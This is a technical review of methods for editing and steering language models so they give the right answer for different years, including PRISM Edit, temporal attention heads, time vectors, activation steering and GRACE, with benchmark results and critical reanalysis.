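The first vector favours Trump under every date, as ROME's edit does. The average, (1, 1), gives the right answer under both dates but a tie when the prompt has no date. Only (1, 2) is right in all three cases. If the later layers did not use the year, no stored vector could be right in all three cases. The last column uses the loss that PRISM Edit minimises, without its regularisation term and with only two names to choose from.

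### PRISM Edit: one vector for three prompts

Huang and colleagues designed PRISM Edit around this possibility. Their tracing suggested that the model recalls the subject first and then applies the year. They therefore look for one vector that the later layers can turn into either answer, instead of storing a separate vector for each date.

The search starts from $v_0$, the model's own hidden state at the subject's last token in the undated prompt. Gradient descent finds an addition $\delta$ that minimises

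$$\lambda_{new}L(p_{new},o_{new};\delta) + \lambda_{old}L(p_{old},o_{old};\delta) + \lambda_{bare}L(p_{bare},o_{new};\delta) + \Omega(\delta)$$

where

$$L(p,o;\delta) = -\log P_{v_0+\delta}(o \mid p), \qquad v^* = v_0+\delta^* .$$

The first term rewards the current answer after a prompt with a new date, and the second rewards the historical answer after a prompt with an old date. The third rewards the current answer after a prompt with no date, which is why $o_{new}$ appears twice. $P_{v_0+\delta}$ is the model's probabilities when $v_0+\delta$ replaces the hidden state, and $\Omega$ penalizes large or disruptive changes. In the main experiments, $\lambda_{new}$ is 1 and the other two weights are 2. The search takes 25 steps on Llama 3.

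PRISM Edit then writes $v^*$ into the weights with existing tools. Like MEMIT, it spreads the change over several MLP layers (here, layers 4 to 8), and it uses a projection like AlphaEdit's. The method is new mainly in how it chooses the target.

Huang and colleagues also tested the target vector $v^*$ separately from the weight change, by placing it directly into the hidden state at layer 8 while the model ran. The model answered all three prompts correctly for 98 of the 100 facts tested. With a vector optimised only for the new answer, it did so for just one fact, because it answered every prompt with a new date correctly but only 2 percent of those with an old date. A single vector can therefore produce the right answer for both dates, at least for facts of this kind.

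Writing the vector into the weights is less reliable than inserting it directly. On the same 100 facts, the edited model gave both dated answers correctly for 74. In 25 of the 26 failures, the vector still worked when inserted directly, so those failures came from the weight change. Possible causes are the approximate formula and interference among the 100 edits, which the editor made together. Most of the failed edits lost the new answer. Of the 26, 7 still gave the current answer and 18 gave the historical one.

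The unedited model's sensitivity to dates also mattered somewhat. Huang and colleagues measured how much changing the date shifted the log-probability of the new answer relative to the old one. The shift averaged 1.143 for the facts that succeeded and 0.810 for those that failed. If a model barely distinguishes the dates before editing, the editor has less date sensitivity to build on, although nearly all the failed facts passed the test with direct insertion.

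### The effect of each term

Huang and colleagues varied the two weights on 100 real changes in Llama 3. The table shows some of the results in percent, with $\lambda_{new}$ fixed at 1.

| $\lambda_{old}$ | $\lambda_{bare}$ | Current dated (CES) | Historical dated (HES) | Current undated (CRS) | Joint (TC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 76 | 67 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 0 | 73 | 77 | 39 | 61 |
| 3 | 0 | 64 | 78 | 36 | 56 |
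| 1 | 1 | 79 | 60 | 78 | 47 |
| 2 | 2 | 79 | 72 | 74 | 59 |
| 3 | 2 | 73 | 74 | 76 | 55 |

Without the undated term, the undated score stays between 36 and 45 percent. Adding the term raises it to around 70 percent or more. A model taught the current answer for 2026 therefore may not give that answer when a question mentions no year. Increasing the weight on the historical term helps up to a point, but then begins to displace the current answer.

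The joint score was highest, at 61, without the undated term. Huang and colleagues chose weights of 2 and 2 because that setting had the best average over all their scores. With only 100 facts, the difference between 61 and 59 is too small to show that the undated term lowers the joint score.

Using ten wordings of each dated prompt in the search instead of one lowered the joint score from 59 to 49 and the score on paraphrased current questions from 55 to 45, but raised the undated score from 74 to 80. The drops are unexpected because Meng and colleagues had found that varied prefixes improved ROME. Huang and colleagues think the extra wordings dilute the signal from the dates.

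### TimeConflict

To test the method, Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called TimeConflict from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They searched for cases where one object replaced another for the same subject and relation, with the new object starting in 2023 or later. The benchmark has 22,708 records, covering 24 relations and more than 18,000 subjects. In one record, the head of Toronto's government changes from John Tory, who left office in February 2023, to Olivia Chow, who took over that July.

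Each record also has a fictional version with a random new object of the same kind, which for Toronto is Thomas Müller. As with CounterFact's false facts, a correct reply then has to come from the edit.

The main experiments use 1,000 records. Three relations (employer, position held and membership of a sports team) account for about 72 percent of the full set, so the researchers included all the records of the 14 rarest relations and sampled the rest in proportion. In some relations, a new answer does not necessarily replace the old one. For example, a person who receives an award in 2023 still holds the earlier ones, yet "award received" supplies 40 of the 1,000 records.

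Huang and colleagues also added dates to part of CounterFact. They kept 6,219 records in 12 relations that can change over time, such as occupation and employer, and assigned the true answer to the past and the false one to the future. In their example, an architect becomes a journalist. One prompt begins "Prior to 2027" and uses "was", and the other begins "From 2027 onward" and uses "has been". Both name the same year, so a model could pass by reacting to the preposition or the tense, without comparing dates.

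### Results on Llama 3

The researchers applied the 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. They gave ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit the old and new facts as two requests, so all three had the historical answer among their targets. The first four columns of scores show percentages for real changes.

| Editor | Current dated (CES) | Historical dated (HES) | Current undated (CRS) | Joint (TC) | Joint, fictional changes |
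|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 12.8 | 11.4 | 10.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| ROME | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 11.9 | 13.4 | 14.9 | 4.0 | 1.7 |
| METO | 30.5 | 39.7 | 20.4 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.6 | 49.6 | 34.1 | 19.4 | 6.5 |
| PRISM Edit | 59.2 | 60.8 | 61.7 | 37.4 | 22.8 |

PRISM Edit has the best score in every column, and its lead is far larger than the reported uncertainty of about 1.5 points. It takes 5.44 seconds per record, compared with 15.10 for AlphaEdit. GRACE, which stores answers outside the original weights, reached a higher joint score on these exact prompts but did no better than the unedited model when the wording changed.

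Across both versions of TimeConflict and the dated CounterFact, PRISM Edit's joint score was on average 23.3 points higher than AlphaEdit's. About half of that lead comes from the dated CounterFact, where PRISM Edit scored 82.4 percent and AlphaEdit 46.8 percent. On real changes PRISM Edit led by 18 points, but the edited model gave both the old and the new answer for fewer than two-fifths of the facts. Rewording the questions lowered PRISM Edit's scores on real changes to 48.1 percent for current questions and 51.1 percent for historical ones.

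Before any edit, Llama 3 answered only 15.7 percent of the historical questions correctly. PRISM Edit raised this to 60.8 percent because the historical answer was one of its targets, so it taught the model most of those answers or at least made them easier to recall. This is useful for someone who wants a model to know both facts, but it means the historical score does not mainly measure whether an edit leaves existing memories alone.

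PRISM Edit's lead on undated questions has a similar explanation. It optimises the undated prompt directly, while AlphaEdit's two requests cover only the dated prompts. A third request for the undated prompt would have made the comparison more even. The scores also don't include locality, so they don't show how much the edits changed unrelated facts.

### Large differences between models

On other models, the same comparison gives very different results. These scores are for the real changes in TimeConflict.

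| Model and editor | Current dated (CES) | Historical dated (HES) | Current undated (CRS) | Joint (TC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 96.8 | 98.1 | 48.0 | 95.3 |
| GPT-J, PRISM Edit | 99.1 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 90.0 | 7.4 | 63.0 | 6.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, PRISM Edit | 71.6 | 63.1 | 70.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlphaEdit | 38.7 | 43.0 | 22.5 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, PRISM Edit | 64.3 | 59.0 | 70.5 | 41.2 |

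On GPT-J, AlphaEdit stored both dated answers almost as reliably as PRISM Edit. On the dated CounterFact it was slightly ahead, with a joint score of 99.8 percent against 99.0. Two separate requests can therefore succeed in some models despite their nearly identical keys. PRISM Edit did better on undated questions and paraphrases. It scored 92.3 percent on reworded current questions, compared with 62.8 percent for AlphaEdit.

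Huang and colleagues suggest that GPT-J's weak handling of dates may interact with AlphaEdit's projection. The averaging example offers another possible explanation. If later layers use the date, an average of two values can produce the right answer for each year but favor neither answer when the prompt gives no date. AlphaEdit's undated score of 48.0 percent fits that pattern, but no experiment has tested this explanation.

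The outcome was the opposite on GPT-2 XL, which learned 90 percent of the current answers with AlphaEdit but kept few of the historical ones, although the edit requests included both. ROME's results on the dated CounterFact also reversed between models. After ROME's edits, GPT-J gave the historical answer for 91.8 percent of facts and the current one for 5.7 percent, while GPT-2 XL gave them for 1.8 and 87.4 percent. The order of the requests might explain this, since a later ROME edit to the same key overwrites the earlier one.

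PRISM Edit has the higher joint score on all four models for real changes, which is good evidence that its target is better than two separate ones. But success on GPT-J does not predict success on newer models. Llama 3 and Qwen3-4B both remain near 40 percent, and Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, is the largest model in the comparison.

### Do the two answers succeed together?

Huang and colleagues take the joint score as a sign of genuine coexistence, as opposed to isolated successes on separate questions. Simple arithmetic can test this claim. Suppose that success on the current question tells us nothing about success on the historical question for the same fact. The expected joint score is then the product of the two separate scores. For PRISM Edit on real changes in Llama 3, that is

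$$0.592 \times 0.608 = 0.360,$$

or 36.0 percent, close to the observed 37.4 in a possible range of 20.0 to 59.2. The next table repeats the calculation for other results on Llama 3.

| Editor and test | CES | HES | Expected if independent | Observed joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM Edit, real changes | 59.2 | 60.8 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| PRISM Edit, fictional changes | 36.0 | 60.2 | 21.7 | 22.8 |
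| PRISM Edit, dated CounterFact | 86.4 | 95.5 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| AlphaEdit, real changes | 43.6 | 49.6 | 21.6 | 19.4 |
| AlphaEdit, dated CounterFact | 64.5 | 80.6 | 52.0 | 46.8 |
| METO, dated CounterFact | 59.4 | 72.3 | 42.9 | 35.0 |
| MEMIT, dated CounterFact | 47.3 | 60.9 | 28.8 | 20.2 |

PRISM Edit's joint scores are about what they would be if the old and new answers succeeded independently of each other. The joint scores rise because each separate score rises, and they add almost no evidence of a mechanism that makes both answers succeed for the same fact. This weakens the stronger reading of "coexistence", although the edited model gives both answers for 37.4 percent of the facts.

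The comparison also favours PRISM Edit in one respect. On the dated CounterFact, MEMIT, METO and AlphaEdit all fall well below the independent figure, but PRISM Edit does not. With the first three editors, a fact that has gained its current answer is more likely to have lost its historical one, as one would expect if the two answers compete for the same place in the weights. The answers could still compete under PRISM Edit if something else offsets the effect, for instance if some facts are easier to edit under every date. Scores for individual facts would be needed to separate the two effects.

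### More than two answers

The main experiments distinguish only years, which is too coarse for a case like Toronto in 2023. Huang and colleagues did not test months or days, and say that these might require more training prompts for each fact.

Huang and colleagues also test only one current and one historical answer per fact, but many offices have a longer record. An edit that makes Trump president from 2025 and Biden president before him has no loss term for Obama, so the loss doesn't measure whether the model still answers correctly for 2014. When the next president takes office, a new two-answer edit would make Trump the historical answer and drop Biden from the target. An editor could add a loss term for each earlier president, but one vector would then have to produce all of their names under the right dates. Huang and colleagues leave that to future work.

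## Changing which year the model answers for

Some facts that seem to need an edit are already in the model. When asked who the current prime minister of Japan is, Llama 2 7B answers Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021. Its training data run to September 2022, and it can name his successor, Fumio Kishida. Govindan, Pagnucco and Song (2025), in *Temporal Alignment of Time Sensitive Facts with Activation Engineering*, obtained the later name without changing any weights, by adding a vector for the year 2022 while the model ran.

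One view is that a model already stores answers for several years, and that editing should change which of them it outputs. The older answers would stay in place because nothing overwrites them, and a single change could update many answers at once. Some researchers look for the components that handle dates and change those, while others shift the whole model towards one period.

### Finding temporal heads

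In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that a model uses for dated facts but not for timeless ones. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are the input, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output. An edge joins two nodes when one passes information to the other through the residual stream. A circuit is the part of this graph that matters most for a particular answer.

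To find the circuit for a subject $s$ and relation $r$ at time $T_k$, they score each edge $e_i$ by how much its removal lowers the log-probability of the right object $o_k$:

$$S(e_i, T_k) = \log \frac{P(o_k)}{P_{-i}(o_k)}$$

$P$ is the probability the full model gives after a prompt with $s$, $r$ and $T_k$, and $P_{-i}$ is the probability it gives when the researchers set that edge's activation to zero. An edge stays in the circuit if its score is above 0.1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing an edge lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.50 to 0.45. The score is $\log(0.50/0.45) \approx 0.105$, so the edge stays. If the probability fell only to 0.46, the score would be 0.083 and the researchers would remove the edge.

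The method, EAP-IG, also uses gradients to rank the edges. It compares a clean input with a corrupted one whose object is correct for a different year. The comparison should therefore pick out edges that handle the date rather than edges that help recall the subject in any year.

Park and colleagues built circuits for 1999, 2004 and 2009 from facts such as David Beckham's team, the president of Argentina and the chief executive of Chrysler. They also built circuits for timeless facts, such as the colour inside a fruit. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, head 0 of layer 15 and head 3 of layer 18 appeared in almost every dated circuit and in none of the timeless ones. Park and colleagues call these temporal heads. Qwen1.5 7B has one at head 15 of layer 17, and the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini has one at head 13 of layer 10.

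These heads attend strongly to the date and to the subject that follows it. Most MLP layers in the circuits appeared for both kinds of fact, and no head appeared only for timeless facts. The models therefore seem to recall all facts with largely the same components, plus a few extra heads when a prompt contains a date.

However, the circuits are incomplete. Park and colleagues score each circuit from 0 to 100 on how well it reproduces the full model, and the dated circuits in Llama 2 averaged 54.56. By their formula, a circuit with that score normally achieves only about two-fifths of the full model's performance. Much of what the model does with a date must therefore happen outside these circuits.

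### Switching the heads off

If temporal heads matter, disabling them should harm dated facts and spare timeless ones. Park and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and measured how the model divided its probability among a list of candidate answers. For South Korea, the candidates are the presidents who held office between 1999 and 2009. If $p(o)$ is the probability of candidate $o$, its score is

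$$\hat p_o = \frac{p(o)}{\sum_{o'} p(o')} .$$

The table shows the average score of the right answer before and after, in percent. TriviaQA is a set of general knowledge questions, scored by word overlap (F1) from 0 to 100.

| Model | Heads disabled | Dated facts | Timeless facts | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Layer 15 head 0, layer 18 head 3 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
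| Qwen1.5 7B | Layer 17 head 15 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | Layer 10 head 13 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

Scores on dated facts fell more in all three models, but the size of the drop varied widely between categories. In Llama 2, nearly half of the fall in the average comes from questions about each country's highest-grossing film, where the score dropped from 23.1 to 9.4 percent. That category has only 33 cases. The score for company chiefs fell from 27.5 to 21.3 percent, and the score for athletes' teams only from 41.9 to 40.0 percent.

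Phi-3-mini has the largest average drop but the weakest evidence for a head that handles dates in general. Almost all of the drop comes from national defence budgets, where the score fell from 73.7 to 11.5. The average across the other six categories went from 29.1 to 28.4. The model's defence circuits also had only two or three nodes and a single edge, and Park and colleagues had to lower the threshold to find them.

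With both heads disabled, Llama 2 still gave the right president a probability of 75.6 percent, down from 80.7 percent. A news article, The Decoder's *Researchers discover how AI models process time-specific knowledge*, overstated this result by reporting that the models lost their ability to recall time-specific information. The heads contribute to that recall, but the model has other ways to use a date, which fits the two paths that Niwa and colleagues found.

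Park and colleagues also report that the model often switched to the president of a different year, especially around the handovers of 2002–2003 and 2007–2008. One would expect this if the heads supply the date. But the score covers only people who held the office at some time, so any wrong answer it records is an answer for another year. It can't distinguish a model that mixes up years from one that has become less certain about the subject. The account of these heads also conflicts with a test in which Huang and colleagues cut connections inside a model, which a later section examines.

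### Dates written in words

A head that appears only with dated prompts might be responding to four-digit numbers rather than to time. Park and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they looked at the circuits for timeless facts, including Roman numerals and the number of sides of a triangle, and the temporal heads did not appear. Then they replaced the year in dated prompts with an event, such as "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" for 2004, and the temporal heads appeared again.

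Another prompt replaced "1999" with "the year of the Champions League final in Barcelona", and the model still named the right football club, Malmö FF. However, the heads' scores were lower than with numbers and did not always reach 0.1. The circuits for presidents also reproduced the model less well, scoring 40.3 out of 100. The heads therefore respond to more than digits, but they respond less to a description of the year than to the year itself.

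### Editing with a temporal head

Park and colleagues then used the heads to change answers. Their edit has four steps:

1. They choose source prompts that the model answers confidently for a given year, such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was". They run these prompts and record a vector from one head at the date's position.
2. They average that vector over the $N$ source prompts.
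3. They take a target prompt that names the same year but gets a wrong answer, and find the last token of its date.
4. While the model processes the target prompt, they multiply the average by $\lambda$, which is 1, 3 or 6, and add it to the same head's vector at that token.

In symbols,

$$a_{src} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{AttnV}\big(x_{src}^{(i)}, l, h\big), \qquad a_{tgt}^{new} = a_{tgt} + \lambda\, a_{src},$$

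where AttnV gives what Park and colleagues call the attention value of head $h$ in layer $l$. It is separate from the MLP value that ROME rewrites. The weights don't change, and the effect ends when the addition stops.

In the main example, the target prompt is about who was president of Russia in 2009. Llama 2 first continued it with "changed to Vladimir Putin". After the addition at layer 18, head 3, it gave Dmitry Medvedev, who was president that year.

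Both prompts contain the year 2009, so the head already has some vector for that year at that position. If the recorded vector were identical to it, a $\lambda$ of 1, 3 or 6 would multiply it by 2, 4 or 7. The edit therefore mainly strengthens a date the user has written. It might correct a model that gives the date too little influence, but it doesn't show that the head could make the model answer for 2004 when the prompt says 2009, or set the year when the prompt doesn't give one.

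Park and colleagues judged success by whether the probability of the right first token rose and by whether the generated text contained the right name. A rise from 1 to 2 percent would pass the first test even if the model still answered "Putin". They tried every head in every layer, and layer 18 head 3 had the most successes in Llama 2. The temporal head also did best in Qwen1.5 7B, but adding Phi-3-mini's temporal head had little effect. They attribute this to the model's small size, but the ablation results suggest another explanation, that its head was never a general temporal head.

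A heatmap shows the success counts for individual heads, but the paper's text gives neither the number of prompts tested nor an overall success rate. So the experiment shows which heads worked best, but not how often a user could expect the edit to work.

### Why the edit can't supply a new fact

The vector that produced "Medvedev" was averaged over several prompts about other subjects, such as South Korea. Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common, which is mostly the year. Nothing in the vector identifies the president of Russia, so the name must have come from the model's weights. The successful edit is evidence that the model had already stored the answer but failed to use it because of how it handled the date.

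The method fails if the model never learned the answer. Llama 2's training data end before Olivia Chow became mayor of Toronto. Strengthening "2023" might make the model less likely to answer John Tory, but it can't supply the name of his successor. An editor would have to add her name to the weights or provide it another way.

The Decoder suggested that developers might update time-sensitive information through these heads instead of retraining whole models. This could work when a model gives an old answer despite having learned a newer one. But people usually edit a model to keep it up to date with events after its training, and this method can't do that.

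### Heads for "before" and "after"

Some attention heads deal with the order of events. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Temporal Token Matters* that models often give inconsistent answers when a question changes from "Is event A before B?" to "Is event A after B?" They used path patching to find the heads responsible for the answers. This method replaces the signal along one route through a model with the signal from another prompt.

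A small set of heads had most of the effect. Some attend to words about time, and others to the marks that separate parts of the prompt. Disabling heads and changing how strongly they attend to these tokens gave further evidence of their role. Yang and colleagues report that adjusting the attention also improved the models' performance. Their method changes how much information a head takes from each token, whereas Park and colleagues add a vector to what the head carries.

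Ordering two events is a different task from naming an office-holder, so these results do not confirm the findings about temporal heads. They may still be relevant to some editing benchmarks. In the dated version of CounterFact, both prompts name the same year, so heads that attend to words such as "prior to" might matter more than heads that respond to the year, but nobody has tested this.

### Time vectors

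Researchers tried to move whole models between periods before anyone described temporal heads. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, trained separate copies of T5 on text from single years or months. They then subtracted the original weights $\theta_{pre}$ from the weights $\theta_t$ of the copy for period $t$:

$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_{pre}$$

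The result is a time vector. Adding it to the original weights gives back the model for that period, and mixing two vectors gives models for the periods between them:

$$\theta = \theta_{pre} + \alpha\,\tau_j + (1-\alpha)\,\tau_k, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

If training on text from 2012 moves one weight from 1.0 to 1.2, and training on text from 2016 moves it from 1.0 to 1.6, an equal mix of the two changes sets it to 1.4.

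Years that are close in time have similar vectors, and mixing the vectors of two years helped somewhat on the years between them. When classifying political affiliation in the years between 2015 and 2020, the 2015 model had an average F1 score (from 0 to 1, higher is better) of 0.689, and the 2020 model had 0.697. An equal mix of the two scored 0.777, while models trained on each year's own data scored 0.834. The benefit was much smaller on news text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was 13.77 for the mix and 13.92 and 13.84 for the two models alone.

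Nylund and colleagues also estimated a model for a later year without labelled examples from that year. They took a task model from year $j$ and added the difference between two ordinary language models:

$$\tau_k \approx \alpha_1\tau_j + \big(\alpha_2\tau_k^{LM} - \alpha_3\tau_j^{LM}\big)$$

This usually helped more as the two years grew further apart. But part of the gain may be unrelated to time, because scaling $\tau_j$ alone also improved results on many tasks.

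The method did poorly when one model had to cover every year. With the smallest T5, averaging all the yearly vectors gave a perplexity of 34.70 on news, slightly worse than the best single-year model at 34.45 and far worse than a model trained on all years together at 29.17. A time vector moves a model towards one period but does not by itself teach it to distinguish between several. The tasks were text prediction, summarisation and classification, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model recalls individual facts.

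### Set the Clock

Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024), in *Set the Clock*, tested factual recall directly. They suspected that a model trained on answers from many years has no reliable way to choose among them, a problem they called temporal chaos. They used Wikipedia tables to build TAQA, a set of 20,148 undated questions, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. Llama 2 70B's answers best matched those for 2019, although its training data run to 2022.

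The paper tests three ways of aligning the model to a year. The simplest adds "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five example questions answered for that year. The second fine-tunes the model on 2022 answers without mentioning a date. The third, the adaptive version, trains the model to state the latest year for which it has an answer, then give that answer. The table shows F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100.

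| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2022 answers | Match with the best-fitting year |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompt for 2022 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 25.7 | 57.9 |

The last column shows the best match between each answer and the right answers for any year from 2000 to 2023. Fine-tuning raised the match with 2022 by 62 percent but barely changed this column. The model switched to answers from a later year without giving more answers that were true at some time, as one would expect if it had already learned the later answers.

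Zhao and colleagues took the training and test questions from different Wikipedia pages, and the model did not improve more on test questions that resembled the training questions. Fine-tuning on answers from random years generally did not move the model towards recent ones, so practice with the question format can't explain the result. Training worked best on questions the model could already answer, but in Llama 2 13B this raised the score only from 19.8 to 20.5 compared with using all the training data, which is weak evidence by itself.

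Fine-tuning could also shift the model to an earlier year. Targeting 2010 raised its score on 2010 answers to as much as 2.8 times the original. The easiest year to target was 2019. Zhao and colleagues think this is because text about the most recent years is still scarce in the training data.

A good prompt did almost as well as fine-tuning for 2022. Fine-tuning mainly removes the need to mention the year, which is useful because most people don't mention it. But it changes the default year for every undated question. All the test questions were undated, so they don't show whether a model aligned to 2022 still answers correctly when a prompt names 2010, which the joint score would require.

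Others have used prompts to hide recent knowledge. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tells a model that its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year and that it must assume it never learned anything later. It includes 689 questions whose answers should change once the later knowledge is gone. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) tries variations on the first paper's instructions. Following such instructions is harder than giving the answer for a stated year, because the model must also avoid reasoning from later events. The date a model states is a poor guide to whether it has complied. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model could state a new current year while its verb tenses still implied the old one.

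### Adding a year while the model runs

Steering can set a default year without training. The method that Govindan and colleagues used in 2025 runs a short phrase such as "2022" through the model and records its activations at a chosen layer. It then adds them to the start of an undated question at the same layer. If $h_p^{(l)}$ is the activation of phrase $p$ at layer $l$ and $c_p$ is its strength, the new state is

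$$\tilde h^{(l)} = h^{(l)} + \sum_p c_p\, h_p^{(l)} .$$

At a single layer, the researchers added the year with a strength of 4. In another version, they also subtracted the word "recent" with a strength of 2. They could instead add the year more weakly at several layers, starting at layer 4.

They tested Llama 2 on TAQA and on a new set of questions about heads of government in more than 175 countries. The table shows F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100. For steering, it shows the score from the best setting reported, which favours steering somewhat because the layers were chosen partly based on the scores.

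| Test and model | Undated prompt | Dated prompt | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of government in 2015, 7B | 28.9 | 53.2 | – | 55.7 |
| Heads of government in 2015, 13B | 32.1 | 53.2 | – | 61.4 |
| Heads of government in 2015, 70B | 33.7 | 58.9 | – | 63.3 |
| TAQA for 2022, 7B | 9.6 | 11.0 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| TAQA for 2022, 13B | 9.8 | 11.7 | 13.7 | 12.9 |
| TAQA for 2022, 70B | 13.0 | 16.0 | 17.7 | 19.1 |

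Steering beat a dated prompt in every row and roughly matched fine-tuning. Making the vectors takes 0.05 seconds, compared with 10 to 30 minutes for fine-tuning. The 70B comparison is less fair because the researchers had the resources for only a reduced form of fine-tuning (LoRA) on that model, and they expect full fine-tuning to beat steering there.

The results for heads of government are more convincing than those for TAQA, because only TAQA has questions that ask for a year. Any answer from this century can earn about half marks on those questions, since years such as "2022" and "2015" share a token. Adding a vector for "2022" might also make the model more likely to write "2022", which would raise the score without changing how it recalls other facts.

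A stronger prompt might narrow or reverse steering's lead, since the dated prompts in the table did not include examples of time-sensitive questions answered for the target year. In *Set the Clock*, a prompt with five dated examples raised the 2022 score of Llama 2 70B by 10.2 points, while steering raised it by 6.1 in the later study. This comparison is rough because the two studies start from different undated scores.

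Adding the year at a single layer worked in layers 4 to 14 of the two smaller models and layers 9 to 24 of the largest. At higher layers, the model went back to its default year. Govindan and colleagues suggest that lower layers build up the meaning of the question and middle layers retrieve the information, so a year added later comes too late to affect the retrieval.

Steered models also answered "I don't know" more often than fine-tuned ones. On 1,000 TAQA questions for 2022, the 13B model gave that answer 110 times with undated prompts, 94 times with steering and 3 times after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may have trained it to guess.

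Govindan and colleagues used the vectors only with undated questions, so the scores don't show what a model steered towards 2022 would answer if asked about 2015. They do suggest using steering and editing together. Steering could bring out the newer answers that a model already has, leaving fewer facts for an editor to rewrite.

Someone still has to choose the year. *TARDIS* (2025) automates the choice with a small classifier that estimates the period of each input. If the classifier gives period $t_i$ a probability $p_i$, the model adds a weighted mix of steering vectors:

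$$\tilde h^l = h^l + \sum_{i=1}^{d} \alpha\, p_i\, v^l_{s \to t_i}$$

Here $v^l_{s \to t_i}$ points from the training period $s$ to period $t_i$. If the classifier gives an input a 70 percent chance of coming from 2020 and a 30 percent chance of coming from 2021, the vectors for those years are weighted 0.7 and 0.3. The accuracy gain was at least as large as with the true period. This works if the input contains clues to its date, but "Who is the president of the United States?" contains hardly any.

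### Year features inside MLP layers

Parts of the MLP layers respond to dates, as some attention heads do. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (Govindan, Pagnucco and Song, 2026) examines these layers using transcoders. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP layer, trained to give the same output with only a few of its units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, which makes it easier to interpret than an ordinary neuron.

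In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, 31 features in layers 4 to 7 were active for dates in general, including one for years starting with "20". About 40 others were specific to each year from 2020 to 2024. Some of these responded to events and people instead of numbers. One feature in layer 7 responded to language about the coronavirus pandemic, and several in layer 14 responded to names and events from particular years.

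Suppressing the 31 general features made the model favour its undated answer over its dated one. For 2020, the probability of the undated answer minus that of the dated answer rose from −0.052 to 0.035, while suppressing 31 random features moved it only to −0.048. Agreement with the model's own answers fell from 0.908 to 0.381 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the 0.514 of its undated answers, so the model did not simply return to its undated answers. Some of the lost probability went to answers that were neither the dated nor the undated one.

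Suppression did not harm performance on mathematics and commonsense questions in Gemma 2 2B or Llama 3.2 1B, but it had a large effect on it in Qwen3-4B. So the clean separation between dated and timeless facts that Park and colleagues report does not hold for every model and every kind of component.

Strengthening features worked less well. The researchers replaced the activation $n$ of each year-specific feature with $5(n+1)$ and asked undated questions. This closed about a fifth to three-fifths of the F1 gap between undated and dated prompts, depending on the year. For 2022, F1 was 0.020 without steering, 0.151 with it and 0.416 when the prompt named the year.

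Govindan and colleagues offer several reasons for the weak result. They strengthened the features at almost every token, which may have produced a confused signal. They also left words such as "current" in the question, which gave the model conflicting cues about time, and they did not change the attention heads that carry the year to other positions.

When they applied Park and colleagues' method to Gemma 2 2B, it found temporal heads in layers 0, 2 and 7 but missed the features in layer 14. Which components count as "temporal" therefore depends on the search method. Damaging one of these components can disrupt a dated answer even if that component alone can't set the year, and an editor who wants to change the year may have to act on several of them together.

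## Storing each dated answer separately

Steering can't make a model name a mayor it never learned about, and rewriting the weights makes the old and the new answer share one matrix. Some researchers leave the original weights alone and keep each edit in a table of vectors, in a copy of one layer, or as text in the prompt. If every dated answer has its own entry, a new answer doesn't overwrite an old one. The system then needs a rule for deciding when an entry applies, and these methods fail mostly because of that rule.

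### GRACE: a stored answer for a nearby question

Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, attached a table called a codebook to one layer of a model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the activation that entered the layer when the model processed the question whose answer was to be edited. The value replaces the layer's output. Gradient descent adjusts the value over 100 steps so that the model gives the desired answer. The radius sets how close another question's activation must be to the key for the entry to apply.

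For a new input, GRACE finds the key $k_i$ nearest to the activation $h^{l-1}$, measured by ordinary straight-line distance $d$, and computes

$$h^l = \begin{cases} v_i & \text{if } d(h^{l-1}, k_i) < \epsilon_i \\ f^l(h^{l-1}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $v_i$ is the stored value, $\epsilon_i$ is the radius and $f^l$ is the original layer. Outside every radius, the model behaves as it did before editing.

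In models that generate text from left to right, GRACE replaces the vector only at the prompt's last token. The model has already processed the date by then, so "In 2023, ..." and "In 2026, ..." can produce different keys. Huang and colleagues compared the states at this token under an old and a new date and found a cosine similarity of about 0.82 in the middle layers and 0.70 in the upper layers. The states at the subject's last token, where MEMIT makes its edits, are much more alike, so GRACE is more likely to distinguish the two prompts.

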